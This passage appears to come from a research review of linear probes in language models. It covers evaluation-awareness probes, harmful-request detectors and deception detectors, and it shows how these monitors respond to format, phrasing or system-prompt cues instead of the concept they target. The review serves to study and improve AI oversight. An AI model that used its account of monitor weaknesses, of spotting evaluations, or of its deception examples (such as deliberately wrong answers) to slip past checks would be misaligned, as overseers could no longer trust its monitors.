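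Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, and the paired probe on all four sets, so that each format appeared with both labels. The table shows the percentage of each set that the probes classified as evaluation at layer 24, alongside the percentage that a detector of format alone would classify that way.

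| Prompts | Correct label | Format alone | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 100 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from test dialogues | evaluation | 0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages | deployment | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages in benchmark format | deployment | 100 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe detects almost nothing but format. Averaged over the four sets, its accuracy is 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. Results at other layers from 8 to 31 were nearly identical. Tone doesn't explain the result. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages in an academic style but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

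This discredits the usual evidence, since a probe that detected only layout would separate benchmark questions from chat just as well. The probe may still track the model's judgement accurately. Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, but the model has only the prompt, and a multiple-choice question looks more like a test than an opening line of dialogue does. If the model uses layout to judge whether it is being tested, a probe that tracked that judgement perfectly would give the results in the standard probe's column of the table.

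Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this possibility in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They asked a range of open models to classify the prompts in Devbunova's dataset, and the best AUROC was only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts. It made much the same mistake as the probe, correctly classifying over 90 per cent of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format.

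### Whether retraining found the context

The paired probe classifies nearly every prompt correctly, and Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. But each of the four sets has its own origin, and Devbunova tested the probe on a held-out 20 per cent of the same sets. The probe could instead have learned that prompts from the benchmarks and MuTual count as evaluation and prompts from ShareGPT as deployment. A linear probe with thousands of dimensions can usually separate four clusters of prompts, however they are labelled. The comparison with the standard probe is also uneven, because that probe was not trained on two of the four sets.

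The perfect score on the MuTual lines is suspicious because an opening line without the rest of the test item contains little that the model could recognize as part of an evaluation. Devbunova uses these lines to approximate conversational evaluation, and MuTual is the only source for that part of the design.

To control for source, a developer could train a probe to separate benchmark questions and ordinary user messages from the other two sets, which is an arbitrary grouping. If this probe also reached about 98 per cent accuracy, the paired probe's accuracy would not be evidence that it had learned context.

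Another option is to test the paired probe on evaluation prompts from new sources. Devbunova came close to this with AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models. The paired probe classified none of the 920 prompts as evaluation. Devbunova takes this as a sign that such probes are not general safety monitors. Because these are test prompts, the result also suggests that the probe had learned to recognize its training sources. It isn't decisive, because a plainly worded harmful request can look like a real user's.

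Devbunova's experiment covers only linear probes in one model. Nayan and colleagues extended it to difference-of-means directions in ten Gemma models. They built the directions from separate contrasting prompts and tested them on Devbunova's dataset. Across the models, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer but averaged only 0.46 to 0.60 over all layers. Some of the best layer's advantage must come from picking the highest of 25 or more results. Any signal for context in these directions is fairly weak.

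Nayan and colleagues still conclude that models have an internal signal for evaluation that doesn't depend on format. Their main evidence comes from test-like and deployment-like prompts in part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). They trained a logistic regression probe on the original prompts and tested it on altered versions of held-out prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, while Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy fell from 57.5 to as low as 33.8 per cent.

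The alterations were too mild to support that conclusion. Each one added the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a certain format or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing, and left the original wording in place. Noël found that word counts alone predict the labels of these SAD prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe that responded only to wording would pass this test too. A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance on the same prompts.

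Nayan and colleagues also looked at sparse autoencoder features in the much smaller Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. Most of the features that differed strongly between evaluation and deployment prompts corresponded to formatting. One responded to parts of a question-and-answer layout, such as the words that introduce the problem and the choices.

### Detectors for harmful requests

Wording may also explain the accuracy of probes for harm, even though harm, unlike evaluation awareness, is a property of the request itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless prompts each time. The probes were consistently more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same collections. Naive Bayes classifiers, which only combine the evidence from individual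 words or short word sequences, scored between 84 and 100 per cent, and mostly above 95.

To find out what the probes responded to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The new requests were meant to be harmless, but the probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of them as harmless. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests without changing their meaning. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in per cent, on requests from AdvBench.

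| Model | Original requests | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

Removing the harm changed the probes' classification of only about a quarter of these requests, while changing the phrasing as well led the probes to classify most of the others as harmless. The probes therefore depended heavily on the requests' phrasing. This conclusion assumes that GPT-4o removed the harm in the first step, but leftover harm would not explain why rephrasing made such a difference.

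A detector that relies on phrasing can also miss harmful requests. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using harmful requests from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The probe was 99.4 per cent accurate on those collections but detected only 0.4 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench. A likely reason is that it had learned to tell questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so such a probe would classify most AdvBench requests as harmless.

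The models themselves did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, with 96.5 to 100 per cent accuracy. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm and that the probes don't use that understanding. They may be right, but the test used the original collections, where alarming words are a good guide to harm, so the models could have scored well by relying on those words.

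Part of the collapse on new data comes from training on such narrow datasets. Fomin combined 18 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing. Across four models, AUROC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Several of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could label their examples correctly just by recognising the source.

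Fomin tried to confirm that recognising sources explains the drop, but couldn't. Fomin trained a second detector on sparse autoencoder features and looked for features whose weights shrank by more than half, or changed sign, when one dataset was left out of the training data. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 did. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that recognising sources causes the drop.

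Better training data can produce a probe that clearly beats the text-only baseline. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". On types of prompt left out of training, probes on four models had an AUROC 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier, so they detect something that word counts miss. On prompts from other collections, however, their advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

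Good performance on unfamiliar data doesn't establish what a probe responds to either. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to the end of each prompt asking the model to classify the prompt, then applied a probe to the activation at that point. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points when the classes were named "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points when they were named "A" and "B" with no explanation of either. An instruction that didn't mention harm therefore produced nearly all of the improvement. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

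## Checking whether the direction survives a change of prompts

After removing one known confound, such as layout, a developer still has only one set of prompts. Another developer studying the same concept would write different prompts and get a different direction. If both directions represent the concept, they should be similar and lead to the same conclusions. To test this, a developer can write several versions of the same contrast, build a direction from each, and compare the results.

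The usual measure of similarity between two directions is their cosine, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance. But even directions with a high cosine can give the same text different scores. The directions (3, −1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0.8, yet the activation (1, 3, 0) scores 0 on the first and 6 on the second.

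A low cosine doesn't guarantee different results either. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), directions found by optimisation were almost at right angles to differences of means (cosines within 0.04 of zero), yet steering with either kind had comparable effects on the behaviour of three models. A developer should therefore compare the conclusions as well as the cosines.

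### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël ran this check on evaluation awareness. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether it increases with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models were more aware of being tested. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models and found no such pattern. Among the three Gemma 2 models, for example, the AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest to 0.586 in the largest.

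Both studies built a difference-of-means direction from one set of contrasting prompts and tested it on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). Noël measured each model's separation on these prompts, which is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. An AUROC of 0.3 counts the same as one of 0.7 because a direction that ranks the two classes backwards still separates them.

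Noël wrote six short introductions that present a task as part of a test (evaluation framings) and six that present it as ordinary use (deployment framings). Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 contrasts, and so 36 directions per model. The task text after the introduction was always the same, so any difference between two directions had to come from the framings.

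The table shows the separation for four Qwen2.5 models with three of the 36 pairs. All three pairs use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session. The last column gives the correlation between separation and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
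| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they happened to write the agent framing, but that it shrinks if they wrote the chat framing. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

A correlation over four models could easily be a fluke. To check, Noël split the test prompts in half and recalculated the slope for every framing pair on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples, so most of the variation in slope comes from the framings rather than the choice of test prompts.

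Two more model families also gave correlations of both signs, from −0.62 to +0.999 over six Qwen3 models and from −0.84 to +0.995 over four OLMo-2 models. But most framing pairs gave a positive correlation in every family, from 58 per cent of pairs for Qwen2.5 to 83 per cent for OLMo-2. Separation may therefore tend weakly to grow with model size, but we can't reliably detect this from a single framing pair.

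### Why the directions differ

Noël also compared the directions themselves in ten models from four families. Two directions from the same framing pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

Both figures follow from taking a difference of means. The same task text appears on both sides of the contrast, so it largely cancels out, and the choice of tasks hardly matters. Even a single task gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the one from the full set. The framings don't cancel because they differ between the two sides. One deployment framing mentions a private conversation and another mentions a job in progress, so one direction includes privacy and the other includes unfinished work. Both also include whatever effect being evaluated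 has.

Noël estimates that 27 per cent of the variance in the directions is common to all the framing pairs, 40 per cent is specific to the evaluation framing and 32 per cent to the deployment framing. The average cosine of 0.37 therefore slightly overstates how similar the directions are across prompts, because some of the directions compared share one of their two framings. Directions that share neither framing would have a cosine of only about 0.27.

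A popular stability test is to split the data in half, build a direction from each half and compute the cosine between the two. Even a cosine of 0.9995 doesn't show what direction other prompt framings would give.

Noël's framings could be seen as different contrasts rather than different wordings of one contrast, because an agent halfway through a job differs from a private chat in many ways that a careful developer would hold constant. Noël also designed the framings instead of sampling them from published work, so the size of the effect depends partly on how varied they are. Still, the standard method doesn't specify which kind of deployment to use, and the correlations from both published studies fall within the range of those from the 36 pairs.

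Research on other concepts also suggests that changing the contrast matters much more than changing its presentation. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched stories about 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking. They built a direction for each pair and presented the stories to Qwen3-8B in five formats. The average cosine between formats was 0.92 to 0.97, so the format barely mattered. But each format puts the same words around both stories in a pair, so those words cancel out, as Noël's task text does.

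In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed the model that wrote the contrasting texts. The average cosine between directions for the same concept was only 0.67.

Truth directions can change even more. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on the same statements preceded by a question asking whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles in many layers. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned, probably because asking for a judgement changes what the model computes, but rewording the request does not. A detector built from prompts that ask for a judgement may therefore work poorly on ordinary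 text.

A low cosine between directions from different prompts can come from too little data, so a developer should rule that out before blaming the prompts. Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from eight stories on each side of the contrast. These directions had a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories, but two directions from separate sets of stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

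### How much of the result belongs to the model

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study the reliability of test scores, can estimate how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains it with simulated data in which language models grade requests written by 120 learners of English. The grade should depend on the learner's request, the object of measurement, but it also depends on the wording of the grading prompt, the model that grades, and chance variation between runs. Prompts, models, and runs are facets, meaning conditions that a researcher could equally well have chosen differently.

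The theory divides the variation in grades among the requests, the facets and their interactions, then predicts the reliability of an average over more prompts, models or runs. In Kishore's example, agreement between repeated runs of one model with one prompt was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when the choice of prompt and model counted as a source of error, the reliability of a single grade was only 0.74. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging four grades from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

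In Noël's study, the object of measurement is the model, and the facets are the framing pair and the items (individual prompts). Interactions matter most. Suppose model A has a separation of 0.20 and model B has 0.10 with one framing pair, and the values are swapped with another pair. Both models average 0.15, so all the variation comes from the interaction between model and framing pair. Adding items would only make the four measurements more precise.

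Noël's results for Qwen2.5 come close to this extreme. Differences between models account for 0.8 per cent of the variance in separation. The reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + E/(kn))

where k is the number of framing pairs and n is the number of blocks of items. M is the variance between models, F is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, I is the variance from their responding differently to different items, and E is what remains. Adding framings shrinks F/k, while adding items shrinks I/n and leaves F/k as it was.

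If M is 1, F is 12, I is 1 and E is 2, the reliability with one framing pair and one block of items is 1/16, or 0.06. Using a hundred blocks of items and one framing pair raises it only to 0.08, because F still contributes 12 to the denominator. Using a hundred framing pairs and one block of items raises it to 0.47.

In Noël's data, F is 13.4 times as large as I. With one framing pair, the reliability is 0.018, and adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021. Adding unlimited framing pairs instead, with the same number of items, would raise it to 0.541.

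The conventional target is 0.80, so even unlimited framings would not be enough if the four models differ as little as Noël measured. Their separations, averaged over the 36 pairs, span only 0.023. The published values for the same models span 0.102, and if the real differences are that large, about nine framing pairs would reach the target. That estimate is optimistic because the 36 pairs reuse the same 12 framings. An analysis that accounts for this reuse calls for 56 evaluation framings.

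These numbers are rough because they come from four models in one family. The model accounted for 3.2 per cent of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent in OLMo-2. For OLMo-2, ten framing pairs would be enough even with the differences that Noël measured. In all three families, though, the interaction between model and framing accounted for more of the variance than the model did.

Details that researchers rarely report can also affect the results. Noël compared 12 ways of carrying out the published method, which differed, for example, in whether they dropped blank tokens and which layers they searched. In one analysis, the choice among these 12 accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other single source. At one stage of the project, changing how a file marked the ends of lines reversed the sign of a main result. An auditor who wants to reproduce a detector's results therefore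 needs the code and the exact prompts as well as the direction.

### What remains of the published results

A direction's separation also needs to be compared with a baseline. Word counts alone separate the SAD test prompts almost perfectly, because the evaluation prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are requests from real users. Activations for such different texts will differ along many directions, so an arbitrary direction is likely to separate them to some extent. Choosing the best of 24 or more layers, and counting rankings in the wrong order as successes, makes an arbitrary direction appear to separate them even better.

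Noël measured this effect by building directions from shuffled labels, using Manek's released prompts and four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's code has two prompt layouts and no record of which one produced the published values, so Noël tried both. Across the eight combinations of model and layout, the average separation from these meaningless directions ranged from 70 to 116 per cent of the published value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published value is 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other.

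The published directions may still contain some information about evaluation. In three of the four models, they beat the meaningless directions by at least two standard deviations with one of the two layouts but not the other. Which models appear to be aware of evaluation therefore depends on the choice of layout, which the code doesn't record.

Chaudhary and colleagues' finding that evaluation awareness grows with model size held up better. The correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël subtracted the separation expected from picking the best layer. This was a fairly weak test, because Noël didn't compare their directions with meaningless ones, which would have required running all 15 models. The finding is also still based on one set of contrasting prompts. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried other chat templates (the standard text that marks who is speaking) on GPT-OSS-20B, the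 best AUROC was substantially lower.

Manek also reported that the best layer for detecting evaluation moves from late to early as models grow. But the AUROC is nearly flat around its peak, so small changes in the test prompts can move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer moved across 26 per cent of the layers in the median model and 83 per cent in the worst case. The best layer may still shift with model size, but this method can't show whether it does.

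Noël attributes the two studies' disagreement about model size to their choice of prompts, which is doubtful because they probably used the same ones. Both describe a synthetic set of 203 contrasting prompts and follow the same earlier study. However, they tested different models. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its small models gave unusually high results and other researchers had reported that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Noël found that the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones with 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Prior exposure to the test data should raise a model's results whatever the framing, so it can't fully explain the small models' high scores. A different set of prompts could therefore have led either study to another conclusion, even if prompts aren't why they disagreed.

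### Keeping what the prompts have in common

About 27 per cent of the variance in Noël's directions is common to all the framings, so a developer could try to keep that part and discard the rest. The simplest way is to average directions from several framing pairs. If no two pairs shared a framing, the average of nine directions would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the common part, compared with 0.52 for a single direction.

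A more elaborate method, from Karlekar and colleagues, is Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). It fits one shared direction plus a separate correction, or residual, for each group of training examples, and keeps each residual at right angles to the shared direction. The groups, which they call environments, can be defined in any way, such as by style of request or by the social group a text is about.

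For example, suppose that harm lies along (1, 1) in direct requests and along (1, −1) in role-play. The shared direction is (1, 0), and the residuals are (0, 1) and (0, −1). When the environment is known, the detector uses

score = s·h + r·h + b

where s is the shared direction, r is the residual for that environment and b is a constant. Otherwise it drops r and relies on s alone.

CARE fits the directions together and fixes the length of each at 1. The main training objective rewards correct predictions from the combined score. An optional objective rewards each residual for predicting the label on its own, and an optional penalty discourages the shared direction from working much better in one environment than in another. Fitting the directions together seems to matter. On the Gemma-2B data with a reversed link between style and harm, CARE's shared direction had an accuracy of 81.5 per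 cent. The accuracy was only 47.0 per cent for a version that first fitted the shared direction by logistic regression and then added the residuals.

Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE on harmful requests, toxic statements about social groups, and a grammar task of identifying whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data, the shared direction or the combined score was significantly more accurate than every other method.

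Including the residual does not always improve accuracy. On Gemma-2B, the combined score was 96.7 per cent accurate when style and harm were linked as in training, but 43.4 per cent accurate when the link was reversed. One likely reason is that the strong link left few training examples for learning what harm looks like within each style.

The shared direction also transferred to new data. Karlekar and colleagues trained toxicity detectors on statements about eight social groups and tested them on statements about five others. Across three combinations of model and layer, CARE's shared direction was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 tests. They also tested the Gemma-2B detector for harmful requests on 400 prompts from WildGuard, a separate safety benchmark. The shared direction was 79.7 per cent accurate, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best other method and 64.7 per cent for CARE's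 combined score.

A developer can test whether the residuals contain part of the concept by giving each example the residual from another environment and measuring how far the accuracy falls. Karlekar and colleagues tried this on partly artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Accuracy barely fell when the shared direction contained the whole concept, but it fell a lot when each environment had its own direction for the concept.

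Another experiment raises doubts about why CARE works. In the grammar task, the environments are simple sentences and sentences with a relative clause. Karlekar and colleagues flipped a growing share of the environment labels, up to half, at which point the labels contain no information about the sentences. On Ministral-3B, with the link between environment and label reversed, the shared direction was 77.6 per cent accurate with correct environment labels and never fell below 72.4 per cent with corrupted ones. Logistic regression was only 7.2 per cent accurate on such data.

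The method can't learn from random labels which part of a direction the environments share, so much of CARE's advantage in this task must come from something other than the stability that Karlekar and colleagues expected of the shared direction. It could come from the fixed length of the directions, or from settings that the researchers had tuned with correct labels.

Neither averaging nor CARE reliably removes a confound that is present in every environment. If all the evaluation framings mention being watched, the common part of the directions will include being watched. Kishore built a similar bias into the simulated grades by making every model favour longer answers with every prompt. Grades averaged over four prompts and three models had a reliability of 0.93 and agreed well with human graders, but they kept the bias because the analysis treated a preference shared by all the graders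 as a real difference between the answers. Kishore could detect the bias only by testing for length directly.

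## Checking the detector against harmless lookalikes

Averaging over many prompts removes only what differs between them. The deceptive examples in a deception detector's training data nearly always contain a false statement or follow an instruction to lie, so averaging leaves these features in, though neither is the same as deceiving someone. Novelists write false sentences without misleading their readers, and an actor who plays a liar misleads nobody. A detector that flags such text is responding to something other than deception.

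A deception detector should score low on text that is false but not deceptive. Psychologists call this discriminant validity: a test does not respond to things that merely resemble its target. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for it with sarcasm and with hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes without meaning to mislead.

### How an instruction-pair probe learns

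Many of the experiments test one design, Apollo Research's instruction-pair probe, on which Bajwa and Poesio based their Pluto conversations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. As in the Pluto conversations, the developer inserts the same unfinished statement as the model's reply to an honest and a deceptive version of the system prompt (the opening instruction to a model). By default, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The developer then trains a logistic regression to predict from the reply's activations which prompt came before it.

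The two classes differ only in how the system prompt affects the activations. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this effect as the model's intent to deceive, but in these examples the model does not deceive anyone or choose its own words.

### False statements that mislead nobody

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Apollo's probes, an instruction-pair probe and a role-play probe, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The role-play probe was trained on scenes in which the model plays a character with something to gain from lying. The test prompts ask the model to say something false, or to repeat someone else's lie, without misleading anyone. Every example is labeled "honest", so every flag is a false positive.

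| Test | What the model does | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | completes a fact ironically | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | plays a game that calls for false answers | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Recital | rehearses a lying character's line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | completes a fact as a 14th-century farmer | 4% | 96% |
| Alien | completes a fact as a visitor from another planet | below 36% | below 36% |
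| Paraphrase | rewords a lie from a story | below 36% | below 36% |
| Translation | translates a lie from a story into Spanish | below 36% | below 36% |

The lower rates at the bottom of the table may not mean that the probes recognise harmless text. Recital, paraphrase and translation all use lies from the same role-play scenes. In the recital example, the reply consists only of the lie. In the paraphrase example, the model also introduces its new version and comments on it afterwards. The detector averages its score over the whole reply, so these extra sentences probably lower it. The alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country, so at least some of those replies aren't false.

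The medieval peasant's replies are more informative. In one, he says that the human eye can see evil spirits in the dark. The instruction-pair probe flags only 4 per cent of these replies, so it can't simply be a detector of false statements. The peasant prompt calls for what the character believes, whereas the prompts for sarcasm and wrong answers call for something untrue. The probe may therefore be responding to instructions to say something untrue, which is close to what its training data contain. The role-play probe flags 96 per cent of the peasant's replies, so it probably responds to falsehood or to playing a character.

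These tests have no deceptive examples to compare with the honest ones. A probe might score sarcasm above the threshold and real lies higher still, in which case a higher threshold would help tell them apart. Until someone finds such a threshold, a service using these probes would flag nearly every sarcastic reply. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes.

### Whether the probe detects intent

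Natarajan and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that instruction-pair probes capture intent. They trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the facts and 0.6 per cent for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues take these results as evidence that the probes capture intent because, they reason, a new prompt changes the kind of deceptive intent, while new facts change only the content.

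But the facts would hardly matter whatever the prompts were about, because each statement appears in both classes and so can't help to predict the label. Changing the tasks hardly affected Noël's directions for the same reason. The 70.6 per cent also depends on how widely each factor varied, and Natarajan and colleagues wrote dozens of prompt pairs but tried only three layers. Their analysis shows that these probes depend heavily on the system prompt, but an instruction to say something false would produce the same result as an intent to deceive.

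Their control prompts are better evidence. They wrote 16 prompt pairs for kinds of deception, such as white lies and forgery, and seven control pairs for harmless behaviours, such as joking and role-play. The control probes' scores clustered separately from the deception probes' scores. A deception probe therefore detects more than unusual instructions.

Even so, the probe with the default prompts flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, its AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before two crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's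 role calls for a lie.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-pair probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But in that test, every false answer followed a character's system prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by responding to the system prompt alone. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

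Another test compares correct replies that break an instruction with wrong replies that follow it. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.170 on such pairs, so it usually rated the correct reply as more dishonest. Since a formatting error isn't deception, the probe's direction must include something like disobedience. That also explains the Boeing example, where the truthful answer goes against the spokesperson's instructions.

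The eight earlier designs that Von Klinski and colleagues tested were all linear, and each failed at least one of three tests. In these tests, truth conflicted with obedience, with the likelihood of the reply, or with the beliefs of the character the model was playing. It is therefore an overstatement to say that the instruction-pair probe detects "intent to deceive". Its direction represents the effects of being told to be dishonest, which may include intent.

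### Why deception is hard to label

Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false statements honest, while von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false statements lies. A detector that did perfectly on one dataset could therefore fail badly on the other. Gupta and colleagues want a detector to identify when the model is trying to mislead someone. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm a user regardless of why the model gave it.

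Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors is the shortage of clearly labelled examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and examples of this are hard to identify.

Some misleading behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned to respond to the name without aiming to change what Alice believes. Researchers can test whether behaviour is a reflex by changing the circumstances. For example, if a dog whines at the door to be let out to play, they can see whether it tries something else when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similar experiments are possible with language models,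 but they take much more work than labelling a transcript.

Role-play is another source of doubt. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent whose facility may have had a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but wrote the reply like a scene in a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK counts this reply as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction for a user who expected it. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such system prompts in real use, most found most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question may have drawn attention to how artificial the scenarios are, so these answers don't establish what a model represents while it plays the agent.

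A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this identity under questioning and was hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen."

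Automatic labelling can miss evidence in the reply itself. In one experiment, a user said that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained to the user that the error was deliberate. A rule that labels every deliberate wrong answer as deceptive would include these replies despite the explanation.

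Researchers could use the model's written reasoning to label its replies as deceptive or honest. This works when the model states a plan to deceive, but they would mislabel any deception it doesn't write about as honest. A detector trained on these labels might also learn to recognise talk about deception.

An AUROC measures agreement with the labels, which limits what it can show. If the "deceptive" examples in a benchmark are mostly role-play, a role-play detector can score well, as in the two-number example, where the AUROC was 0.98.

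### Aiming at known falsehoods

A developer can avoid some of these problems by detecting known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. The developer then has to label whether statements are true, which is easier than labeling what the model intended. However, early truth probes failed a simple test.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B's activations for true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate. On negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 per cent. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18 per cent. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the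 training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53 to 60 per cent. The probes were small neural networks with four layers, so the failure wasn't due to using a single direction.

A single direction can work much better when it is trained on better data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on plain and negated facts, then added questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. There, the true answer disobeys the system prompt and is very unlikely, so neither obedience nor likelihood can serve as a proxy for truth. When both answers were placed after a character's prompt, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B. It scored 1.000 on all three confound tests, which is unsurprising because the training data were designed to remove those confounds. On the two Gemma models, its AUROC on the characters' answers was at least 0.900.

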